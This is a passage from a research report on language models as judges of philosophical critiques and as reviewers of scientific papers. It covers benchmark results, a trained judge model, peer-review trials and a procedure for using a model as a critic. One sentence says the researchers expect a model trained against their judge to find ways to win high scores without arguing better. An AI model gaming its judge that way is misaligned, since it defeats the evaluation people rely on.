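One item concerns the is-ought gap, the supposed impossibility of deriving what someone ought to do from purely factual premises. The position text claims to bridge the gap with an argument about characters from P. G. Wodehouse. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The text describes both premises as factual, because the first is about what a person believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

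A critic accepts that the argument is valid but objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, gave it 0.9.

The critique fails because the first premise only reports Aunt Dahlia's belief that Bertie ought to marry. Someone who thinks he should stay single, or that nobody has any moral obligations, can still accept that premise. A commitment record would mark "Bertie ought to marry Madeline" as "reported" at this point, and the author asserts it only in the conclusion. The critic treats the reported claim as asserted, much as the outcomes critique of the promise essay treats a granted claim as the author's own.

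A better critique of the same argument targets the second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Claiming this includes claiming that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. A defender of the argument could reply that the second premise implies no obligation by itself, since Aunt Dahlia might have had no moral beliefs. But this critique at least locates the moral assumption in a premise that the author has to assert, whereas the first critique locates it in a belief that the author only reports.

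Opus 4 wrote that the first premise is grammatically descriptive but "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content", and called this a well-known fallacy. So it noticed the fact that defeats the critique, then set it aside. Similarly, some models noticed that the rabbits were infertile but still calculated the Fibonacci sequence. The critique may have seemed right to Opus 4 because it was familiar, since a hidden "ought" is one of the first faults philosophers look for in arguments of this kind. One example can't establish that, but length can't have caused the error, because the whole argument is three sentences long.

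Cooper and colleagues count this among Opus 4's largest mistakes on the dataset. They consider it a fairly typical kind of error, because the model reached the wrong conclusion without thinking much. Showing models a few rated examples first made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures.

### The first results, from 2025

To compare models, the researchers used the weighted pairwise ranking error, which considers two critiques of the same position at a time. The error is zero if the model puts them in the same order as the expert. If the model reverses them, the error is the difference between the expert's two overall ratings, and if it rates them equally, the error is half that difference. Emery Cooper gave the two is-ought critiques 0 and 1, so a model that rates the bad one higher has an error of 1. Reversing two critiques with ratings of 0.43 and 0.45 gives an error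 of only 0.02. The final score is an average over the pairs for each position and then over positions.

GPT-5 had the lowest error, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. The average error of random ratings should be half the average difference within a pair, so that difference must be about 0.35. GPT-5 therefore got about 23% of the comparisons wrong, if comparisons with larger differences count for more. Its lead over OpenAI's o3-pro (0.083) and Claude Opus 4.1 (0.090) could be due to chance, since each score has a margin of error of nearly 0.02. Two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, did no better than random ratings. Within each company, newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones.

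Extended reasoning made little difference. The table shows half of the ten pairs that the researchers compared.

| Model | Error without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |

The error was lower with extended reasoning in six of the ten pairs, higher in three and equal in one, and most of the differences were well within the margin of error. The researchers' best guess is that models learn this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it does not carry over to conceptual questions. But the basic instructions told every model to think step by step, so the models in the first column could also write a short chain of thought. The comparison is evidence that more reasoning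 of the kind available in 2025 added little, and it doesn't show how models would do without writing any reasoning.

A second measure takes more of the rubric into account. If Δ stands for the difference between the model's rating and the expert's, ignoring its sign, the loss on a critique is

0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue).

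When the expert finds a critique too unclear to understand, only the overall and clarity ratings count, with equal weight. On the bad is-ought critique, Opus 4's ratings differed from Emery Cooper's by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73. Its average loss was 0.242.

By this measure, GPT-5, the best model of 2025, predicted Emery Cooper's ratings less accurately than other specialists did, though the gap was not enormous. On the 209 critiques that both she and Oesterheld rated, his ratings had an average loss of 0.139 against her first ratings, while GPT-5's had a loss of 0.208. Two other experts had losses of 0.151 and 0.159 against her ratings.

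### Where the experts disagreed

Four to six experts independently rated a further test set of 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. They reduced most of the large differences to 0.3 or less. They had disagreed most often because they interpreted the position or critique differently, or because they had different views on how much detail a critique needs to refute a position.

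In one case, the experts still disagreed widely about whether the author had already taken an objection into account, or "priced it in". The author wants every residential district to match the country's ethnic proportions, and would relocate households, with compensation, if housing quotas failed. The critic replies that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The experts' overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts choice, but the author gives no sign of having weighed that restriction. Cooper and colleagues note that such cases would be clearer if the positions contained more background.

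The ratings have other weaknesses. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so the scores largely measure agreement with her. She also rechecked her largest disagreements with the strongest models. This may have moved some of her ratings towards theirs, although most of the benefit seemed to come from rechecking alone.

A more serious problem is that quality correlates with style in this dataset. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the long critiques the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. The researchers suspect that a model could score well just by recognizing these differences in style. Comparing critiques of the same position does not remove this problem, since one may come from a model and the other from a researcher.

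### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026 LMCA had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined it with two other tests into an index, with LMCA making up 60%. ACCoRD, which makes up 20%, tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, a model should never consider A and B together more probable than A alone. The remaining 20% comes from DTBench, which has 407 multiple-choice decision theory questions about situations such as dealing with a near copy of oneself.

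The index runs from 0 for random guessing to 100. On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. These results exclude models released after that date, so the best current score may be higher.

A perfect judge would not score 100 on LMCA, because the experts' ratings are noisy. Cooper and colleagues estimate the ceiling at about 85, based on how closely the experts agree with each other. A judge that scored 85 on LMCA and 100 on both other tests would score 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91 on the whole index, which is therefore the index's ceiling. They expect LMCA scores to start levelling off near the ceiling in about a year, though they call this a loose estimate. DTBench already has little room left for improvement, since Claude Fable 5 answered 98%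 of its questions correctly.

The index can rise without better judgments of critiques, because two fifths of it measures something else. If Opus 5 had perfect scores on the other two tests, it would need only 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6. Differences between companies can also affect the trend, because each point on the chart is the most generally capable model that a company had released at the time, and those models differ in many ways besides how well they understand arguments.

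These scores are not comparable with the ranking errors of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the LMCA results, explains that the newer score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, so a model that rated every critique exactly 0.2 too high would still score 100. Unlike the ranking error, the newer score also compares critiques of different positions, so a model scores higher if it can predict which positions tend to attract good critiques.

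LMCA can also test how well models write critiques. One model writes a new critique of a position that already has three rated critiques, and a second model rates the new one using those three as examples. Cooper and colleagues find these ratings fairly accurate and hope to add such a test to the index.

### Training a model to judge critiques

Asking a model to reason about each critique and averaging several attempts takes a lot of time and compute. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used LMCA to compare other models and found that most responses from Qwen3.8-27B hit a 1,024-token limit before reaching a rating, so it raised the limit to 4,096. In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* described a method that needs less compute. It uses the experts' ratings to train a model that answers with a single digit from 0 to 9.

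The researchers calculate the rating as the average of the digits, weighted by the probability that the model, Qwen 3.6-27B, gives to each. If the model puts all its probability on 4, the rating is 4. The rating is also 4 if the model gives 0 a probability of five ninths and 9 a probability of four ninths, although this leaves it unclear whether the critique is worthless or excellent. To discourage such splits, the training rewards probabilities that form a bell curve around the expert's rating, so probability placed near that rating is penalized less than probability placed far from it.

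Before any training, the researchers compared single-digit ratings given without reasoning with ratings given after a chain of thought. Reasoning reduced Qwen's ranking error only from 0.108 to 0.100, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.8's from 0.065 to 0.050. The test was small, and the Opus figure without reasoning is approximated from eight short answers, but the result suggests that reasoning before rating helps a strong 2026 model more than one would expect from the 2025 comparison.

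The untrained Qwen model rated bad critiques much too highly. The table covers critiques in one test set that an expert rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the worthless critique | Number | Untrained model's average rating | Rated 0.9 or higher before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The model gave top marks to worthless critiques about three times as often when a model had written them. Fluent and confident writing may have misled it. But the percentages behind this comparison represent only about 17 and 4 critiques, and the average ratings differ much less. Most of the problem seems to be that the model overrates bad critiques, whoever wrote them.

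The researchers also acknowledge that how LMCA was built could explain part of the difference. Models had filtered the model-written critiques for the dataset. According to the 2025 paper, the team added critiques on which its best model judges disagreed, and some that those judges rated highly, whether correctly or not. The worthless critiques were therefore partly selected for fooling a model. The researchers think this effect is fairly weak because nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen 3.6-27B in particular. Even so, the 29% is not an estimate of how often a model would overrate an ordinary bad critique by another model.

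Training did more than lower the model's marks. A judge that never gave high marks would also score 0% in the last column, but the trained model also ranked critiques better than the untrained one in all five of the researchers' splits of the data into training and test sets. It closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8. In one split, training with twelve passes through the data instead of three reduced the ranking error from 0.111 to 0.053, although it used only 262 rated critiques.

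So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model much philosophy. The researchers conclude that the model could already judge such arguments better than it did when simply asked. This supports the view that some of the weaknesses in this area are easy to fix, and it shows that a modest number of expert ratings can be used for training where no program can check the answer. The researchers have not yet used the judge to train a model to write critiques. They expect a model trained that way to find ways to get high scores from the judge without arguing better.

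To test whether the model had merely learned to recognise a style, they reworded the critiques and also translated them into Mandarin. The improvement remained after the rewording. In Mandarin it disappeared in two of the five divisions, but the model with longer training did almost as well in Mandarin (0.055) as in English. This is good evidence that the model did not rely on particular wording.

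Giving a paraphrase the same rating is weaker evidence that the model compares each critique with the position. A judge that ignored the position and rated each critique by how sensible it sounded would do the same. To detect such a judge, researchers would need to keep the critique fixed and change the position, for instance by having Alice limit her utilitarianism to a finite world. If the rating of Bob's objection about infinite well-being did not fall, the judge had not taken her limitation into account.

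### Compact arguments and a rising score

The positions in LMCA range from one line to essays of many pages. Cooper and colleagues give no average length, but the four positions printed in their paper are about 75 to 115 words long. The promise essay, at roughly 6,000 words, is more than fifty times as long as any of them. The researchers adapted 168 positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums, and took 41 from philosophy coursework. Models wrote most of a further 68. Short items take an expert about 5 to 15 minutes to rate, and some take more than half an hour.

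At least one longer text caused the kind of trouble this report is about, a blog post by Oesterheld on beliefs about one's own place in the world, such as which of several identical copies one is. The raters could not agree on whether the post's main conclusion was that such beliefs still matter to people with a pragmatist outlook, or whether this was one of several conclusions. Their answers determined how central they considered a critique of an assumption near the beginning of the post.

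This evidence suggests that LMCA mainly tests how well models judge short arguments. Some items may require connecting distant passages, but the published scores combine all lengths, and the researchers do not report how many positions contain a concession or a withdrawn claim. A model could probably reach the ceiling without being able to follow an argument that changes over twelve pages.

A rising score still shows that models' ratings are getting closer to those of a small group of specialists, on questions with no answer that a program can check. This counts against the view that models cannot learn to judge philosophical arguments at all. The mistake about Aunt Dahlia involved the status of a claim within three sentences, and eliminating such mistakes would also remove one cause of bad critiques of long texts.

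A high score on short positions would also make failures on long ones easier to interpret. Researchers could expand Alice's defence of utilitarianism into four versions of an essay and ask a model to rate Bob's objection about infinite well-being against each. In the first, Alice never limits her claim. In the second, she limits it to a finite world in the next sentence, and in the third, ten pages later. In the fourth, she limits it early on but withdraws the limit ten pages later. Experts should rate the objection high in the first and last versions and low in the other two. Suppose a model matched the experts' ratings on the first two versions but rated the objection as highly in the third as in the first. This would show that the model can account for the limit's effect on the objection, but failed to do so across ten pages.

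## Models as reviewers of whole papers, and how to use them

Most positions in LMCA are short, whereas the reviewer of a research paper has to read thousands of words. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare models with human reviewers, and the models often do well. But readers can like a review that gets the paper wrong, so it matters what each study measured.

### Gauntlet and twenty computer architecture papers

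The result most favourable to models comes from computer architecture, the design of processors and memory. *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* (Aggarwal, Chithra and colleagues, 2026) introduces Gauntlet, a system in which Claude Opus 4.5 reviews a paper five times, each time instructed to act as a different expert. One expert reconstructs the mechanism, one questions the choice of benchmarks, and one checks the simulations. The system picks the other two to suit the paper's topic, from about 90 descriptions of specialists. The model writes each review without access to the others. A synthesis stage then receives the paper and all five reviews and combines them into one analysis, with instructions to preserve disagreements.

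Ten graduate students each analysed two recent papers in their own area without help from AI. They had a week per paper and wrote about a paragraph on each of four questions: how the mechanism works, why it works, what is weak in the evaluation, and what the paper leaves unsaid. Gauntlet answered the same questions. Judges, most of them students from the same group, then compared the student's analysis with Gauntlet's for papers they had not analysed themselves. They knew which analysis was Gauntlet's because they recognised its uniform style, even after the researchers tried to disguise it.

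The judges preferred Gauntlet's analysis in 15 of the 20 comparisons and the student's in four, with one tie. On average, they gave Gauntlet 23.05 points out of 25 and the students 19.15. Gauntlet's biggest advantage was in naming specific, real weaknesses. It had almost no advantage in calibration, which means being suitably confident and not confidently wrong.

The judges only had to read a paper's abstract and introduction. That is enough to tell whether an analysis is clear and specific, but not whether it misdescribes a later part of the paper. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore say that they measured how good the analyses seemed to trained readers, not whether the claims in them were correct.

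They know of one misreading that a judge caught, a single sentence in which Gauntlet confidently misinterpreted the main contribution of a paper they call MagiCache. The judge, who had technical expertise, gave Gauntlet 22 points and the student 17, but still clearly preferred the student's analysis. Adding up points for separate qualities hides how much damage one error can do when it concerns the claim that everything else depends on.

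The students won two other comparisons by one point, because they explained the mechanism well enough for a reader to reconstruct it. They won the fourth because Gauntlet listed trivial weaknesses alongside serious ones. In the tie, Gauntlet described the paper's hardware precisely but skipped its software, so it could not explain where the main speedup came from.

The researchers also compared Gauntlet with two simpler ways of prompting the same model on 98 papers, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Gauntlet beat a one-sentence prompt on 97 papers and a prompt describing a single sceptical expert in detail on 94. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the gain to the structure of the system, but they did not test its parts separately, so the synthesis stage's contribution is unknown. Gauntlet also reads each paper several times, and five independent reviews without synthesis might have done nearly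 as well.

### Accurate quotations and wrong emphasis in 102 articles

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a literature that Schultz already knew in full. Schultz had led an earlier review of 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Four of the articles are about the plume, 14 use it as an integral part of their argument, and 84 mention it only in passing.

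Three models received all 102 articles and filled in a table with one row per article, giving the role the term played, a supporting quotation and its page number.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations that matched the article word for word | 100 of 100 | 101 of 101 | 94 of 101 |
| Substantial discussions recognised | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Passing mentions classified as substantial | 66 of 84 (79%) | 34 of 84 (40%) | 65 of 84 (77%) |

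The models were much worse at deciding whether an article's argument depends on a sentence about the plume, which requires the rest of the article, than at copying the sentence, which is retrieval. Part of the gap may come from a low threshold for calling a discussion "substantial". A model with a low threshold would recognise every real discussion but misclassify many passing mentions, which is what happened. But a critic with the same threshold would treat an author's aside as part of the thesis and overestimate how central any objection to it is.

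The models then wrote a review of the whole literature. Their instructions prohibited calling anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it, and required a closing ledger that listed each claim, the articles for and against it, and the strength of the evidence. Gemini's review still claimed "absolute consensus" on one point, and Schultz found all three models unusually confident about where the literature agrees. The ledger resembles a commitment record for a whole field, but the models produced it only after writing the review.

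Gemini also attributed a sentence to an article when it actually came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. It also wrongly described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do. The original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. This could be a preferred reading, or the model may have repeated the description from the articles it had read.

### Finding errors in published papers

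Models do better when an error has a definite location and can be proven to be an error. SPOT, a test introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), contains 83 manuscripts with 91 known errors, including duplicated figures and faulty equations. Of these errors, 59 were corrected after publication and 32 led to retractions. The best system in the original study found 21.1% of the errors.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tests two systems on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single pass, and Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which runs on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). Comparing these results with the earlier 21.1% is unreliable, because the original grader required matching keywords and the new one accepted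 any logically equivalent description. The errors had also been public for some time, so some may have been in Gemini's training data. Comparing the two new results with each other is fairer, since the model and the grader were the same.

PAT divides a paper into segments and spends more computation on the difficult ones. The agent that examines a segment also receives the full paper, so it can concentrate on a few pages and still consult the rest. A final agent merges the reports and uses web searches to check for invented papers and theorems. In a paper on Banach spaces, the single pass accepted a false claim, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

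These scores count only the errors found, but a survey of authors gives some idea of the false alarms. Google offered PAT, with an earlier model, to people submitting papers to the computer science conferences STOC and ICML. PAT reviewed over 4,700 papers, and 857 authors answered the survey.

| Authors who said that | STOC | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback was very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
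| The feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| It found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

Many authors evidently found the feedback helpful even though a good deal of it was wrong, probably because they know their own papers and can quickly discard a mistaken objection. One of the most common complaints was that PAT had misinterpreted a correct argument and flagged it as wrong. An editor who has not read the paper closely would find such objections much harder to discard.

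### Reviews at a conference and in *Nature* journals

The largest live trial took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference whose reviewing ran from August to November 2025. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that each of 22,977 papers received one AI review, labelled as such, and at least two human reviews. In a voluntary survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, above all for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Factual errors and misreadings were among the five most common complaints in written comments, but the researchers did not count how many reviews misread a paper.

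Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in copies of published papers. A single request to the model caught 42.9% of them, and the full system caught 63.9%. The system examines a paper's story, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance in separate stages, then combines the findings and checks the result against the paper. For four of the five kinds of error, the final review caught more than the stage designed to find them. But the significance stage caught 53% of significance errors, and only 45% appeared in the final review. Combining reviews can therefore lose correct observations, so Gauntlet's synthesis stage may have lost some too.

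Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, came closer to counting misreadings, though not in a live trial. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The papers averaged 8,820 words, about 50% longer than the promise essay. The scientists rated a criticism as correct if its main point was clear and the problem existed in the paper.

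| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often important. The models' instructions limited them to five criticisms per paper, which may have helped them avoid trivial points.

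In 37 written comments, the scientists reported that a model had marked something as missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, listed the lack of correction for a known bias in climate models as a flaw in a study of future air quality in China, but the paper describes the correction over several lines, with an equation. The exceptions critique of the promise essay makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues attribute the mistake to the way the system summarises what it has read when its context window fills up. That can't explain every case, since Gemini apparently missed the description of an MRI method only because it had no heading of its own. The comments were optional, so this count doesn't show how often the models make the mistake.

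Sometimes a passage elsewhere in the paper weakened an objection without refuting it. One of GPT-5.2's objections was that a method for finding genetic variants lacked an independent test on human data. A scientist thought this was valid but "somewhat offset by the benchmarking on other organisms", which GPT-5.2 had not mentioned.

GPT-5.2 also read a study of bacterial communities as claiming a universal law. A scientist replied that the authors made no such claim, "although the AI would have had a good point if they did". The mistake is understandable, because the paper describes all the communities as having "collapsed to a universal line". People in the field apparently understand "universal" more narrowly, so rereading the paper might not have corrected the mistake.

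Other comments suggest that models can connect some distant passages. Fifteen praised the models for noticing inconsistencies between sections, such as a mismatch between the abstract and the results. Comparing the two statements is enough to reveal such a mismatch, but a concession changes what an earlier statement contributes to the argument without making either statement false.

### Human reviewers misread papers too

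Human reviewers also overlook what a paper says. In reviews from AI conferences, *ReviewScore* (2025) found that the paper already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions, and that 15.2% of the weaknesses they listed were wrong about the paper or rested on a false premise about it. *Sem-Detect* (2026) counted 0.32 clear factual errors per human review and 0.03 to 0.17 per AI review, depending on the model. But it deliberately left out misinterpretations, the errors that matter most here.

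The length of a review also affects how many mistakes the author has to deal with. In Kim and colleagues' study, AI reviews contained 4.2 criticisms on average and human reviews 8.8. At GPT-5.2's error rate, 4.2 criticisms would include about 0.6 incorrect ones, and at the best human reviewers' rate, 8.8 would include about 0.7. This rough comparison suggests that an author would have about as many wrong objections to discard from either kind of review.

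Different models make the same criticisms more often than different people do. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two models and about 3% of pairs from two people. So if three models all write that the promise essay ignores exceptions, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among three people.

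### First-hand reports from philosophers

Philosophers who show their own work to models rarely publish enough detail for readers to tell what the model misread. Noichl's *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* (2024) gives one of the clearer accounts. He asked OpenAI's o1-preview to check the final draft of the essay for typos. In it, he complained that models could not reliably say which European countries begin with Q, and o1-preview called the example misleading because there are none. It was right about the countries, but checking this took no understanding of the essay's argument. Noichl also reports that other models he tested informally that year were hard to keep consistent through long arguments.

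In a pilot study for the essay, Noichl had GPT-4o extract philosophical positions from 1,025 papers. For each position, GPT-4o recorded a definition, a number from −1 to 1 for how far the author opposed or supported it, and the supporting passage. The result resembles a commitment record, and a map based on it grouped the papers sensibly. But a single number per position can't record a change of mind. The promise essay would get a positive number for "promises bind", and nothing would show that the author narrowed the claim on page 8.

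More recent reports appear in the July 2026 comments on *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. A commenter called Michel gave Claude a 700-page PDF of an epic poem and asked where a couplet appeared, and Claude invented the book and line numbers. Claude failed at retrieval here, and the text was not an argument or Michel's own work.

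Matthew Braham replied that a user should require the model to give a location for every claim and allow it to return nothing when it is unsure. He had used Claude to grade short answers in an ethics exam and thought it graded the 49 scripts more consistently than he did. Claude also reported nearly identical wording in three students' answers and flagged that it might have mixed them up. Each answer was only about 30 words long, so this is evidence about how models handle many short texts rather than one long one.

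Kenny Easwaran, another commenter, suggested a program that splits a long text into paragraphs and asks the model about each one separately. That would work well for his example, finding metaphors about birds, but badly on page 4 of the promise essay, because a model given only "Since only outcomes matter, a promise has no weight of its own" would have no sign that the author was arguing under a supposition.

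People are more likely to report striking successes and failures than ordinary results, and none of these users compared models or repeated the request systematically. None of them described a model misreading a concession in their own paper. Their reports are useful for ideas about how to use models, but they aren't evidence of how often models lose track of an argument.

### A procedure for using a model as a critic

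If a model writes out its reading of a text before making objections, the author can correct that reading more easily. The following procedure is based on that idea.

| Step | What to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have the model write a commitment record, with a page number and short quotation for each change of status. | Tested for accurate quotation, but only plausible as a way to improve critiques |
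| 2 | Have the author or a second reader correct the record. | Plausible |
| 3 | Restate the relevant concessions and withdrawals beside the request for objections. | Tested on financial filings, plausible for arguments |
| 4 | Require each objection to quote the author's best reply in the text, or to state that there is none. | Plausible |
| 5 | Check separately how central each objection is. | Plausible |

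In the first step, the record should show where each supposition begins and ends, and what the author concedes or withdraws. Page numbers and quotations make the record quick to check. Al Kalbani and colleagues could verify every quotation in the models' tables with a program, but had to search the written reviews for quotations by hand. The full text should stay in the context window, because models in *STAGE* gradually lost earlier developments when they worked only from their own descriptions.

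The second step is the most important, because any error left in the record will affect every later step. Checking the quotations is not enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol quoted accurately every time but still misjudged the term's role in most of the passing mentions. The author can correct the record fastest but may remember a concession that is not in the paper, and a second reader is more likely to notice that it is missing. When the author and the second reader disagree about a claim's status, the passage probably needs rewriting. A second model is a weaker check than a second person, because models often make the same points.

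The third step is based on Liu and Liu's experiment, in which a short restatement of a passage influenced a small model far more than a second copy of the passage did, and possibly too much. The restatement should therefore report only what the author says, as in "On page 8 the author concedes that a promise does not bind when keeping it would lead to someone's death", without adding that this answers an objection.

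The fourth step makes the model look for the passage that would defeat its objection. Existing systems have similar checks. The AAAI-26 system checked its draft reviews for inconsistencies with the paper, and a tool by Kim and colleagues considers a paper's stated limitations when it rates how serious a problem is. The published scores are for whole systems, so they don't show how much these checks help. Requiring an exact quotation guards against the model inventing a reply, and allowing the answer "none", in line with Braham's advice, makes it less likely to abandon a good objection.

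How central an objection is needs a separate check, because models tend to mix trivial objections with serious ones, as Gauntlet did, and an untrained model rated many worthless critiques highly in the LMCA tests. A useful question is "If this objection succeeded, which part of the author's final position would she have to give up?" This works best in a new conversation that contains the text, the corrected record and the objection, since a model's earlier replies can influence its later ones. The answer is advice, and the author still has to decide.

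### The procedure applied to the promise essay

The critic who writes "The author assumes only outcomes matter" quotes page 4. A correct commitment record shows that the author grants this claim for the sake of argument on page 3 and rejects it on page 5, so the sentence on page 4 is part of the supposition. If the model instead lists that sentence as asserted, the author can catch the mistake when she checks the record. If she misses it, the model could still catch it in the fourth step, because the best reply to the objection is that she rejects the supposition on page 5. The fifth step would show that she has nothing to give up, since her conclusion on page 11 does not depend on the claim.

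The objection "The author ignores exceptions" applies to the thesis as stated on page 1, but the record shows that she withdraws that version on page 8. Restating her concession beside the request makes the model less likely to raise the objection by mistake. If the model raises it anyway, it has to quote page 8 as the author's best reply. The objection would be central to the original thesis, but the question in the fifth step is about her final position, which already includes the exception.

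The procedure should also let good objections through. One good objection is that the author needs to explain why a life outweighs a promise while the needs of a hospital do not. The best reply the model could find is on page 5, where she says it would be unacceptable to break the promise to the dying man for the sake of the hospital, but she doesn't explain the difference there. The objection also bears directly on page 11, because without an explanation she has no clear reason to stop at one exception. It therefore passes the fourth and fifth steps.

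The procedure is weakest on the version of the essay in which the author narrows her thesis with the single word "ordinarily". A model that expects a defence of promises without exception may leave that word out of the record. Unless the author or second reader corrected the record, the restated concessions would omit it too, the model might find no reply to the exceptions critique in the text, and the critique would wrongly seem central.

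### Tasks for a model and tasks for a reader

Models are already useful for checking individual steps, especially in mathematics, where a counterexample can prove a step wrong. They are also good at listing possible objections. In Kim and colleagues' study, 26% of the models' criticisms matched nothing the human reviewers had written, and about 82% of these were correct. An author who knows the text can go through such a list quickly, so a few wrong objections waste little time.

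It still takes someone who has read the whole text to judge what the author's final position is, whether the text already answers an objection, and how much of the position the objection threatens. In specialised work, that person also needs to know the field, as the misunderstanding over "universal" shows. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that students write their own analysis before looking at the model's. This also makes them less likely to adopt a misreading from the model and then find the paper easy to criticise. Someone who has not read the promise essay can use a model's review to collect questions about it, but has to turn to page 8 to find out which the author has already answered.
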